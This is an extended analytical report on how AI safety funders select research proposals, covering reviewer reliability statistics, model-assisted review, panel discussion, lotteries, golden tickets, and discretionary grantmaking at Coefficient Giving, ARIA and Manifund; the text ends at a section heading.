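Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that self-interest explained why evaluators gave low scores to work similar to their own, and concluded that it did not. This is only mildly reassuring for a scheme of this kind, because the people submitting ideas were much more junior than the evaluators, with about a tenth as many publications on average, and probably posed little threat to them.

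Expertise is a bigger problem in AI safety. When applicants review one another's proposals, a call that attracts mathematicians and economists who are new to the subject will also have them as reviewers. They could judge one another's methods reasonably well but would be poor at judging whether a safety idea is original. Applicants would also have to show unpublished plans to people who might use them, and some would object to this if their project included details of how to defeat a model's safeguards. Review by applicants therefore suits a first cut of short applications better than a final choice between full proposals, particularly if a few specialists check the results.

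### Language models as reviewers

Some funders already use language models to reduce the work of reviewing. According to Thelwall and colleagues, the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses them to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, which people then quickly check to catch mistakes.

In the largest of the recent tests, Thelwall and colleagues had six models score 2,267 proposals submitted to two British research councils in 2023. They compared these scores with those of the original reviewers and panel members using rank correlation, where 1 means two lists are in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed most closely with the human scores when the researchers averaged its answers to ten differently worded requests.

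| Comparison | With reviewers | With panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Model and the experts' average score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Model and an individual expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One individual expert and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as they agreed with one another, though this reflects the reviewers' low agreement as much as the model's ability. It agreed much less with panel members, who could see the reviewers' comments before scoring and judged only the proposals that had passed the first stage.

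The test probably understates what models can do, because it used small and medium-sized models that could run offline, as the proposals were confidential, and gave them only two sections of each application. Even a high correlation would show only that a model ranks proposals as reviewers do, including any bias against novel work. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a more direct test, which plants known faults in genuine proposals and checks whether models find them. A safety funder could do the same with a few old applications before relying on a model for new ones.

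An older set of proposals gave similar results. Sandström (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found an average correlation of 0.22 between models' and experts' scores on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Thelwall and colleagues report that there were 142 applications and that Gemma did better when it saw only the title and summary (0.33) than when it read the full text (0.24). Gemma may have responded more to the general pitch than to the details of the plan, but the sample is too small to be sure.

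Sandström suggests using models for initial screening or to break ties. The following estimates of the effects of screening are rough, and assume that a model's scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores and that both follow a bell curve. If the funder rejected the third of the 300 proposals that the model scored lowest, it would need about 38 fewer reviewers but would lose about five of the 30 proposals that reviewers would have liked most. If it rejected only the lowest tenth, it would need about 11 fewer reviewers and would lose about one of those 30. Having people check the rejections, as la Caixa does, could recover some of the lost proposals.

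Thelwall and colleagues also suggest instead replacing one of the three reviewers with a model. This would reduce the people needed from 113 to 75, and no proposal would be rejected on the model's score alone. But a human reviewer's unusual scoring affects only eight proposals, while a model's would affect all 300. Running it ten times would not help much if it made the same mistake each time. Applicants could also run their drafts through the same model and adjust the wording until the score improved.

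Using AI models to review proposals creates a conflict of interest in AI safety that other fields don't have. A funder might, for example, use a Google model to score a proposal to study the dangers of Google's models. No evidence has emerged that models favour their makers when they review grants, but a funder could easily check by having models from several companies score the same proposals.

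## How reviewers' scores become a ranking, and how far it can be trusted

In the imaginary call, 300 proposals get three reviews each, and the funder can afford 30 awards. Each reviewer gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10, with 10 the best. The programme officer averages the three scores, perhaps after the reviewers have met and changed some of them, and sorts the proposals by average. The funding line falls below the thirtieth. If the thirtieth proposal averages 7.67 and the thirty-first 7.33, one more point from one of the thirty-first's reviewers would have tied them.

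Whether that gap means anything depends on how much the scores would have differed with three other reviewers, which inter-rater reliability measures. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) defines it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. The rest comes from reviewers scoring the same proposal differently. If the total variance of the scores is 10 units and differences between proposals account for 3, the reliability of a single review, r, is 0.3. This is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same set of proposals.

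Averaging helps because it leaves the differences between proposals alone and shrinks the noise. With three reviews, the 7 units of noise fall to 7/3, or 2.33, and the reliability of the average is 3 / (3 + 2.33), or 0.56. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of reviews, k:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies it to the imaginary call with r at 0.3. The last two columns are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve and reviewers judge independently. "The best 30" are the proposals that would rank highest if an unlimited number of reviewers scored every proposal. Picking those 30 is the most any panel can aim for, though all those reviewers could still be wrong.

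| Reviews per proposal | Reliability of the average | How many of the best 30 get funded | How many of the 30 winners a second panel would also pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 15 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 21 | 17 |

Choosing proposals at random would give 3 in both of the last columns, so even one review is much better than none. With two reviews per proposal instead of three, as NSF now allows, this funder would miss one or two more of the best 30. Going from three to ten would find about six more, but the funder would need 3,000 reviews, or 375 people reading eight proposals each, in a field with about 600 technical researchers.

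Proposals near the funding line are the hardest to separate. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, a proposal that scores a third of a point higher than another has only a 60 per cent chance of being the better one. The chance rises to 77 per cent with a gap of one point and 93 per cent with a gap of two. The funder can therefore be fairly confident that its first choice is better than its hundredth, but choosing the thirtieth over the thirty-first is close to random.

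A funder can therefore get more from its reviewers by distributing reviews unevenly. With the same 900 reviews, it could get two for every proposal, drop the 240 proposals with the lowest averages, and use the remaining 300 reviews on the other 60. Those 60 would have seven reviews each, and seven reviews have a reliability of 0.75 by the formula. However, two unlucky reviews could eliminate an excellent proposal at the start.

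### The same proposals, reviewed again

The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is not far from what researchers have measured. In 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon reported an early test in which about four new reviewers scored each of 150 proposals that NSF had already judged. NSF had funded 25 and rejected 25 from each of three programmes, in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The correlation between the old and new average scores was between 0.60 and 0.66. When the researchers ranked each programme's 50 proposals once by the old scores and once by the new, a quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Chance alone would have put half of the proposals in that position, so the researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and half on which reviewers it drew.

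Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this made an ordinary result sound like a scandal. NSF's programme officers said they relied heavily on reviewers' written comments, so a different ranking by score would not necessarily have changed the decision. Half the proposals in the sample had been funded and half rejected, unlike in the real pool. Harnad added that the 25 per cent figure added nothing to the correlations, which the arithmetic supports. If individual reviews correlate at 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of 0.63, and two sets of scores with that correlation would place about 28 per cent of proposals in opposite halves of the ranking. "Half luck" is a fair description of what four noisy reviews produce, and using more reviews would reduce the role of luck.

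It is less clear whether funders could also make each review less noisy. Stephen Cole later argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that reliability is low because researchers at the frontier of every discipline lack consensus, not because peer review is faulty or reviewers are biased. If he is right, AI safety funders should expect low reliability whatever they do, because so much of the field is at the research frontier.

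*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in the largest recent dataset. It analysed the 89,284 reviews that met its conditions, out of 134,991 collected from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The reliability of average scores, based on three to five reviews, was 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need between 8 and about 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

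Most of the disagreement in the Norwegian data came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Many people blame harsh and lenient reviewers, but stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and adjusting every reviewer's scores for leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5 per cent. Reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members did. Disagreement was 6 per cent lower among in-depth reviews, so time spent reading may help a little. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

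They also found that reviewers can agree closely even when their scores are unreliable. Reviewers at one of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, differed least from one another, yet its single-review reliability was the lowest, at 0.18. Its scores were bunched together, so there was little difference between proposals to detect. If every reviewer gave every proposal a 7, they would agree perfectly, but the funder would have no ranking. The same caution applies to the high agreement reported in a study of a European Union fellowship scheme. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain that agreement.

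### Why one experiment found no agreement at all

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers score 25 applications and found no agreement among them. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Other writers have since used the study to claim that peer review is completely arbitrary.

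Erosheva and colleagues showed why that claim goes too far. NIH had eventually funded all 25 projects, so the sample contained no truly weak ones. Removing weak proposals reduces the differences between proposals but not the reviewers' noise. In the example with 3 units of difference and 7 of noise, if the good proposals differ by only half a unit, reliability falls from 0.3 to 0.07, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

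One study used a sample of 2,076 NIH applications covering the full range of quality and estimated the reliability of one review at 0.34 and of three at 0.61. When the study kept only the best-scoring two-thirds, the estimate for one review fell to exactly zero. It also showed that the usual statistical method can return zero when each proposal has only two or three reviews, even if the true reliability is higher.

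*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) avoided the second problem by getting about 26 reviews of each application. In the study, 412 scientists each scored three applications from a set of 48. Half were applications that NIH had funded on the first attempt, and half were early versions that it had turned down before funding a revision. For overall impact, the score that matters most at NIH, three reviewers gave a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 to reach 0.5. This sample also lacked hopeless applications, so reliability was probably lower than it would be across everything NIH receives.

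| Proposals | Number | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, funded and rejected (1981) | 150 | 0.18 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Australian Research Council, weakest removed | 2,331 | 0.15 to 0.17 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 |
| NIH, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
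| NIH, projects funded sooner or later | 48 | About 0.08 | 0.2 |
| NIH, projects funded sooner or later | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows come from a comparison by Erosheva and colleagues. The averages cover between about three and five reviews.

So the low figures don't prove that peer review is arbitrary, but they are the relevant ones for an applicant near the funding line. A funder with money for one proposal in ten has to choose among good proposals, and reviewers have little basis for telling them apart. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found a similar contrast when it tested whether pairs of reviewers would put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from where the threshold lies, since a reviewer who rates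 a proposal fair and one who rates it deficient differ by a full point but both reject it. Still, a funder has to act on the verdict, and reviewers agree much more often on which proposals to reject than on which to fund.

Some criteria are also harder to judge than others. The NIH reviewers in the experiment by Forscher and colleagues agreed most about the researcher leading the project, and agreed on little else. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on the significance of the research would take 17 to 21 reviewers. The experimenters suspect that reviewers counted a researcher's papers and grants, which anyone can do consistently whether or not the count predicts good work. An AI safety funder that gives track record more weight to raise reliability could therefore make its ranking more stable but less useful, especially for people new to the field.

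None of these measurements comes from an AI safety funder. Such a funder could calculate the reliability of its reviewers' scores in an afternoon if it had kept each reviewer's original score. Outsiders would need the same scores, with names removed, but neither the UK AI Security Institute nor Schmidt Sciences included them when announcing awards.

### What panel discussion does to scores

A panel meeting is supposed to correct individual mistakes, such as when one reviewer misses a flaw that another can explain. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They set up four panels of 8 to 12 experienced NIH reviewers, gave them applications from a shared pool of 25, and filmed the meetings.

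They followed NIH's usual procedure, in which three assigned reviewers scored each application and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half. The three reviewers announced their scores at the start of the discussion and again at the end. The other panellists then scored privately, and were expected to stay within the range of the three final scores or say openly that they were going outside it.

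Because of this rule, the final scores of a panel of twenty are not independent, so using k = 20 in the reliability formula would greatly overstate their reliability.

Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but moved the panels further apart. On three panels, the typical gap between the highest and lowest of the three assigned reviewers' scores fell from about two points to about one or less, and the fourth panel's gap also halved. Average reliability within a panel, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.09 before the meeting to 0.67 for the final scores of all members. Reliability between panels fell from 0.23 to slightly below zero. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

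On NIH's scale, where lower scores are better, three panels gave one application preliminary averages of 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3. After discussion, they gave it 2.0, 2.9 and 5.0. A fourth panel had ranked it too low to discuss.

The films suggest how this happens. In one panel, all three reviewers of an application announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed it to 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3. Each panel had worked out for itself what the numbers meant, and nobody on the first panel could know that another panel interpreted them differently.

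The sample was small, and the widening gap between panels narrowly missed statistical significance. But Pier and colleagues point to a compatible result from an earlier Finnish experiment, in which 30 reviewers, split at random into two panels, judged the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make their scores more reliable. The agreement a panel reaches through discussion is therefore poor evidence that its ranking is right.

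Discussion can still change who gets funded. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites research on a large set of panels in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. A funder could keep much of the benefit of discussion and avoid some of the social pressure by recording scores before the meeting, using it to settle factual questions, and asking each reviewer to explain any change in writing. It could then compare the rankings from before and after the meeting.

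### The NeurIPS experiments

Evidence about luck in peer review also comes from machine learning itself, although it concerns conference papers, not grants. NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, sent some submissions to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *The Review Lottery* (2026), the committees reached different decisions on 25.9 per cent of the papers in the first experiment and 23.0 per cent in the second. The 2021 experiment covered a tenth of all submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran it, concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its review.

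A disagreement rate of 23 per cent and a list that is half luck describe the same result, though the first sounds much milder. Suppose that each committee accepts 23 papers out of 100, and that they disagree about 23. Each must then have accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is about half its list. They agree about the other 77 papers, most of which both rejected.

The earlier assumptions give almost the same result. With an r of 0.3 and three reviews, two committees that each accept a quarter of submissions would share about 52 per cent of their choices. If they each accepted only a tenth, they would share 36 per cent. At an acceptance rate of 7.5 per cent, roughly the Alignment Project's success rate, they would share a third. Beygelzimer and colleagues also warned that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary. An applicant rejected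 in a very competitive call has learned little about the quality of the proposal.

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results that reviewers of a paper can examine. AI safety proposals often go to researchers from the same conferences, so they are unlikely to be much easier to judge than papers.

### Do better scores mean better research?

A reliable score could still be useless, because reviewers might all prefer the same fashionable methods and be wrong about what will work. Predictive validity is how well scores predict project outcomes. To measure it, a funder has to decide what counts as a good outcome. Most studies count papers, citations or patents.

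The large study most favourable to reviewers' scores is Li and Agha (2015), whose text appears in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. It covered more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Grants with better percentile scores, which rank an application against others, led to more publications, citations and patents, as the blog Nintil summarises. An ability to find the best projects would matter a lot, because a few grants produce most of the impact. The median grant in the sample led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291.

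Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent and found that, within that group, scores predicted productivity poorly (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*). *Research Funding*, which draws on the same analysis to argue for lotteries, describes the predictions as barely better than chance.

The two findings are compatible. Li and Agha's data included at least 27,000 grants with scores outside the top fifth, so they compared excellent scores with middling ones, while Fang and colleagues compared excellent scores with very good ones. NIH reviewers may be able to tell a strong project from an average one without being able to rank the strong ones, which fits the reliability figures. Fang and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a funder that can afford only the top fifth or less.

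Both studies could follow only the projects that NIH funded, which makes scores look less predictive than they are. Suppose that scores and eventual success have a correlation of 0.4 across all 300 proposals in the imaginary call. Among the 30 that win funding, whose scores are all high, the correlation would be only about 0.18. With so few projects, a funder could easily fail to detect any relationship and wrongly conclude that its reviewers had contributed nothing.

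Other problems can bias the results in either direction. Wang notes that a project funded despite a poor score is not a typical poor-scoring project, because someone at the agency had a reason to choose it. Funders also often renegotiate projects after review, so the team may carry out something different from what the reviewers scored.

The American stimulus package of 2009 offered a partial way around this problem. With the extra money, NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 projects below its usual funding line, alongside 458 above it. In the study Wang describes, research from the two groups had about the same citation impact per dollar. This supports the view that the exact position of a funding line matters little. It doesn't show that the institute could have funded its worst applications with equal success, because it still chose which 165 projects to fund.

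Wang gets closer to a full test by studying a conference instead of a funder, because rejected papers usually still exist and other researchers can cite them. He studied 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. The few highest-ranked rejects each year were noticeably better cited than rejects picked at random, so average scores carry some information even below the cutoff. But citations may not track what an AI safety funder wants.

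### Averages, divided reviewers and new ideas

When scores are averaged, one very low score can cancel out two high ones, which critics say creates a bias against bold ideas. This is an error only if the enthusiastic reviewers tend to be right more often than the one who gave the low score, who may have noticed that the experiment can't work.

Averaging the scores of only a few reviewers can help a divisive proposal. Imagine that half of all qualified reviewers would give a proposal 9 and the other half would give it 4, while everyone would give a rival 6.5. Both proposals would average 6.5 across all qualified reviewers. If each gets three reviewers and the funding line is 7, the rival always falls short, but the divisive proposal is funded whenever at least two of its reviewers are admirers, which happens half the time. If AI safety researchers are split over whether a line of work matters,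 the teams doing that work may get funded about half the time, and should probably reapply after a rejection.

A critic may hurt such proposals more by speaking in a meeting than by only sending in a low score. Wang cites evidence that negative information from one reviewer has disproportionate weight in a group, and discussion has been found to move applications down more often than up.

There is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that panels disfavour novelty. Wang summarises a systematic review of 105 studies, which found that a bias against innovative work was the clearest documented effect of grant review. NIH also seems to penalise researchers who change direction when they apply to renew a grant. In the medical school experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, scores fell for the most novel fifth of proposals.

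A low score for a novel proposal isn't always a mistake, because untested ideas fail more often. To show that panels are too cautious, researchers would need to know how the rejected novel projects would have turned out, and they rarely do. Disagreement among reviewers isn't a reliable sign of novelty. A study of 49 journals found that reviewers disagreed about as much at every level of novelty.

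*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found no link between disagreement and later citations in 227 biomedical projects, each scored by a median of 10 reviewers. These projects were the 11 per cent of applications that had won funding, so most of the divisive ones had probably already been rejected. Another study that Wang cites did find that ICLR papers with inconsistent reviews attracted more citations, even among the rejected papers.

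In AI safety, the most plausible danger is that panels will mark down proposals on unfamiliar problems, even when the methods are ordinary, while a novel method for a familiar problem may still do well. Reviewers agree least about how important research is, and in this field importance depends on contested beliefs about future AI.

### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

If reviewers can't separate the thirtieth proposal from the thirty-first, a funder can use a partial lottery to choose among proposals near the cutoff. Reviewers first score every proposal. The funder might then fund the top 15 outright, reject the bottom 240, and draw 15 more at random from the 45 in between.

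Panel decisions already involve a good deal of unacknowledged chance. Wang describes an analysis of 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won grants. When it simulated drawing different reviewers, 59 per cent of the winners sometimes lost, and only 9 per cent of all applicants won every time. An open lottery makes the role of chance visible and prevents anyone from tipping a close decision towards a friend. Applicants who lose the draw also learn that they were good enough but unlucky.

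Most funders that use lotteries set a minimum standard and draw from all proposals that meet it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among them, and notes that this design may reject a clearly better proposal and fund a worse one. If the minimum is 6, a proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 9 has the same chance as one with 6, 6 and 6. Researchers who reanalysed Swiss scores proposed limiting the draw to proposals near the funding line, where the ranking is most uncertain.

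At the edge of a band, a tenth of a point can still determine whether a proposal enters the draw with a one-in-three chance or has no chance at all. This is less harsh than an ordinary funding line, where the same difference determines whether the proposal is funded.

The results so far concern fairness and cost more than the quality of the research. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German funding line that drew lots before peer review. The lottery was associated with more women among those selected and with lower estimated costs, because reviewers had fewer applications to read. Drawing lots before review saves far more work than drawing lots among near-equal proposals. The paper also cites a description of the partial randomisation process for the 2025 round of a scheme run by Formas, a Swedish research council. According to Wang, applicants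 to the lottery scheme in New Zealand favoured random selection by about two to one.

A funder shouldn't expect a lottery to pick better projects than the scores do, because the scores contain some information and a random draw contains none. The argument for a lottery is that the funder loses little by using one among proposals with similar scores. An AI safety funder would have another reason for caution, because it may care about how its projects fit together, and a random draw could select five studies of the same question. The funder could hold a separate draw for each subject, but with 15 awards to make, there might be only two or three per subject.

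### Letting one reviewer carry a proposal

NSF plans to try the opposite approach with golden tickets, which let one reviewer's conviction override the panel's judgment. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in its Villum Experiment programme one such ticket since 2017.

Reviewers would often have a rejected proposal to use a ticket on. Wang reports that in part of a Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line. It is harder to tell whether a lone supporter knows something that the average score doesn't reflect. The published study of Villum's scheme can't settle this because it used interviews and surveys about risk-taking.

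Wang used the rejected ICLR papers for an indirect test. He imagined that the conference could accept 10 per cent more papers each year and compared several rules for choosing the extra papers. He measured the outcome by citation percentile, which is a paper's citation rank among all of that year's submissions two years later. The table shows how far each rule beat a random draw from the rejected papers.

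| Rule for choosing extra papers | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually strong supporter | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

To find papers with a lone supporter, he measured the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Choosing papers by this gap did no better than a lottery. Choosing by the highest single score worked fairly well, but mainly because a paper with one very high score tends to have a good average too. Once he adjusted for the average, the advantage disappeared. He also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, in which only one paper had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. The two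 groups were cited almost equally.

So a funder with extra money would probably do better to lower its funding line than to pick out proposals that a single reviewer scored highly. But the ICLR reviewers had no golden tickets. A reviewer who has only one ticket for eight proposals may think harder than a reviewer who gives a paper a 9, and may use knowledge that a score doesn't express. Wang could also find citation records for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. He compared average citations, which could easily miss the rare project that transforms a field, and that is the kind of project supporters of golden tickets hope to fund.

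AI safety funders would also have to plan for the number of tickets. In the imaginary call, giving each of the 113 reviewers one ticket would create nearly four tickets for each of the 30 awards. The funder would have to restrict tickets to a small panel, or set aside perhaps three awards and let the ticket holders compete for them. It would also need stricter conflict-of-interest rules than for ordinary reviews, because a biased ticket decides the award, whereas a biased score moves the average of three scores by a third of its error.

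## Decisions by individual grantmakers, alone or pooled

Every grant at Coefficient Giving depends on one person's conviction, as with a golden ticket, because a staff member investigates the proposal and decides whether to argue for it. Other funders give individuals even more freedom, or use an algorithm to combine their judgements.

### From a 300-word form to a grant

In early 2025, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, it ran an open call for technical AI safety research proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) put the likely spending at roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. When the budget can grow, a grantmaker can ask whether a proposal is good enough instead of whether it ranks above a fixed cutoff.

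Technical advisers helped Open Philanthropy choose 21 research areas before it opened the call for proposals, but the process it described to applicants gave the advisers no vote on individual proposals. Open Philanthropy starred eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others, including entirely new approaches to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. This discretionary funder thus warned applicants that it would be hard on unfamiliar ideas, a fault critics usually attribute to panels. It also admitted that the list favoured subjects its evaluators already knew.

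The university team that wants to know whether a language model can hide its abilities would have found its subject on the list, but not starred. It would have sent a 300-word expression of interest and could have expected an answer within two weeks. Some applicants were asked to revise the idea and resubmit it. If invited, the team would then have sent its research plan, timeline and budget, and spoken to the grantmaker by video. A short call was likely to be enough for a small grant, but for a larger one Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss its biggest concerns further.

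Grantmakers typically also ask people who have worked with the applicants about the applicants' ability. They then write an internal recommendation, which senior staff approve or reject. These staff are busy and usually know much less about the subject than the grantmaker, so part of the grantmaker's job is to persuade them, and a good project can be rejected because the memo argues for it badly. Legal checks follow approval and must be completed before the grant is paid.

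Open Philanthropy allowed up to two weeks for the first stage and aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving a full proposal. The total was about ten weeks at most, plus the time applicants spent writing. The Alignment Project planned to take eight to ten weeks with a panel, so letting individual grantmakers decide doesn't by itself make a large funder fast.

### What grantmakers do besides choosing

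A panel normally recommends for or against a finished proposal, while a grantmaker can also ask for changes. The grantmaker might suggest that the hidden-abilities team hire an engineer, or that it drop its second experiment and double the budget for the first. The grantmaker might also offer money for the second year only if the first year's tests work.

Advocating for projects is part of a grantmaker's job at Coefficient Giving, whereas the UK AI Security Institute kept its research sponsors off the final panel to avoid advocacy. Coefficient Giving's approach keeps the advocate's knowledge, which the UK arrangement loses, but it leaves the senior approver as the main check on a grantmaker who has become too attached to a project.

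Grantmakers also develop proposals themselves. They might notice that no organisation works on a problem, write a plan for a new one, and approach people who could found it. A member of Coefficient Giving's technical team has said that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

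Grantmakers also support small projects early. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. It grew into MATS, which now trains groups of about 100 people and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's chief executive has cited the grant as one that did not look important at first. Judging the method would require knowing how many similar grants from the same years came to nothing.

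Seeking out founders leaves staff less time for other applicants. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work. Anyone can apply through an open call, but a grantmaker looking for founders will tend to start with people colleagues already know.

### One director's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, builds programmes around the ideas of individual programme directors, whom it hires for a few years at a time. Each director writes a thesis about something that might be possible, then funds a set of projects to test whether it is.

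David Dalrymple, the first director of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, wanted to test one approach to safe AI. Researchers would build a mathematical model of, say, a power grid. Software would then check an AI system's plans against the model and allow only those with a proof that the risk was acceptably low. Some teams would develop the mathematics, others the AI systems and others the applications.

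These projects depend on one another, so a panel that scored each proposal separately could easily pick ten good ones that don't fit together. Under ARIA's calls for the programme, experts inside and outside the agency were to assess proposals. The director then made the selection and had to justify it internally. ARIA told applicants it expected proposals to be strong on some criteria and weaker on others, whereas the Alignment Project required a pass on all five of its criteria.

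The drawback is that the projects share their director's assumptions. If nobody can model the messy parts of the world precisely enough for a proof to mean much, most of the programme loses its purpose. A panel that chooses unrelated projects is less exposed to a single mistake of this kind.

### Regrantors with budgets of their own

Manifund gives individuals the most freedom, because each of its regrantors can make grants alone. Most of them have other jobs in AI safety. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) puts their budgets at $50,000 to $400,000. Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste in projects, at least five hours a month free, and no easy access to other philanthropic money (Manifund, 2025). A regrantor finds a project or answers a request on the website, and can write a public explanation of the grant. Manifund can get the money to the recipient in under a week.

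The 22 regrantors have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the 2025 programme, which ran into mid-2026, about half of the 146 grants were for $5,000 or less. Many paid for conference travel or a small piece of software.

Richardson, who works for Manifund, reviewed six of the larger grants in April 2025 and called his opinions low-confidence. His favourite was a $143,200 grant made by four regrantors in 2023 for research on how structure forms inside a model during training. The recipients later founded Timaeus, a research organisation. Evan Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored the project's leader and so knew things about him that other donors did not. Under normal conflict-of-interest rules, that mentoring might well have kept Hubinger off a review panel.

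His other two successes were $37,000 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter that covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it, and $9,000 towards a survey of AI safety research. The survey is a less obvious success, because one of the two regrantors who paid for it was less enthusiastic than Richardson, and it got about half as many votes on the forum LessWrong as the previous edition.

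Richardson also picked three grants that he thought fitted the programme badly.

- **$200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark.** The proposal was confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that a test for advanced models could help companies improve them.
- **$250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety.** The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, was the centre's own executive director. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support the centre could give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old and that an earlier grant of his would make a fairer example.
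- **$100,000 to SaferAI, which studies risk management.** Richardson feared that it was growing faster than its inexperienced leaders could handle. The regrantor, Adam Gleave, stood by the grant and pointed out that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money.

Manifund's co-founder noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to organisations that already had plenty of money, and to come from one very busy regrantor. The pattern partly continued after the review. In the 2025 programme, eight projects received about $1.1 million, more than half of the total. One was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. It received $135,000 from four regrantors in a period when another funder recommended $1.3 million for it. Regrantors defended this partly by saying that Lightcone can't get money from many of the usual sources.

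The concentration also shows that regrantors don't judge in isolation. Seven of those eight projects had at least two regrantors as backers. The eighth, an Australian research group, received $150,000 from Joel Becker, who wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his view. Regrantors can consult as many people as sit on a panel, but they aren't required to.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated the 2023 grants like shares in a startup and calculated that they would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that regranting had cost in total. But this measures whether regrantors anticipated what a larger funder would like, not whether they made AI safer. Richardson also thought Timaeus would probably have found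 the money elsewhere some months later.

When many people can each make grants alone, both unusual but excellent projects and harmful ones are more likely to be funded. Suppose that each of 13 regrantors has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the promise in a strange but excellent project. If they judge independently, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one funds it (1 − 0.95¹³). The same is true of a harmful project if each regrantor has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. A panel that needs a majority would nearly always reject both. Regranting is therefore better suited to projects that can at worst waste a little money than to projects like the benchmark, which could do damage if Richardson's worry was right.

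### Pooling judgements by averaging

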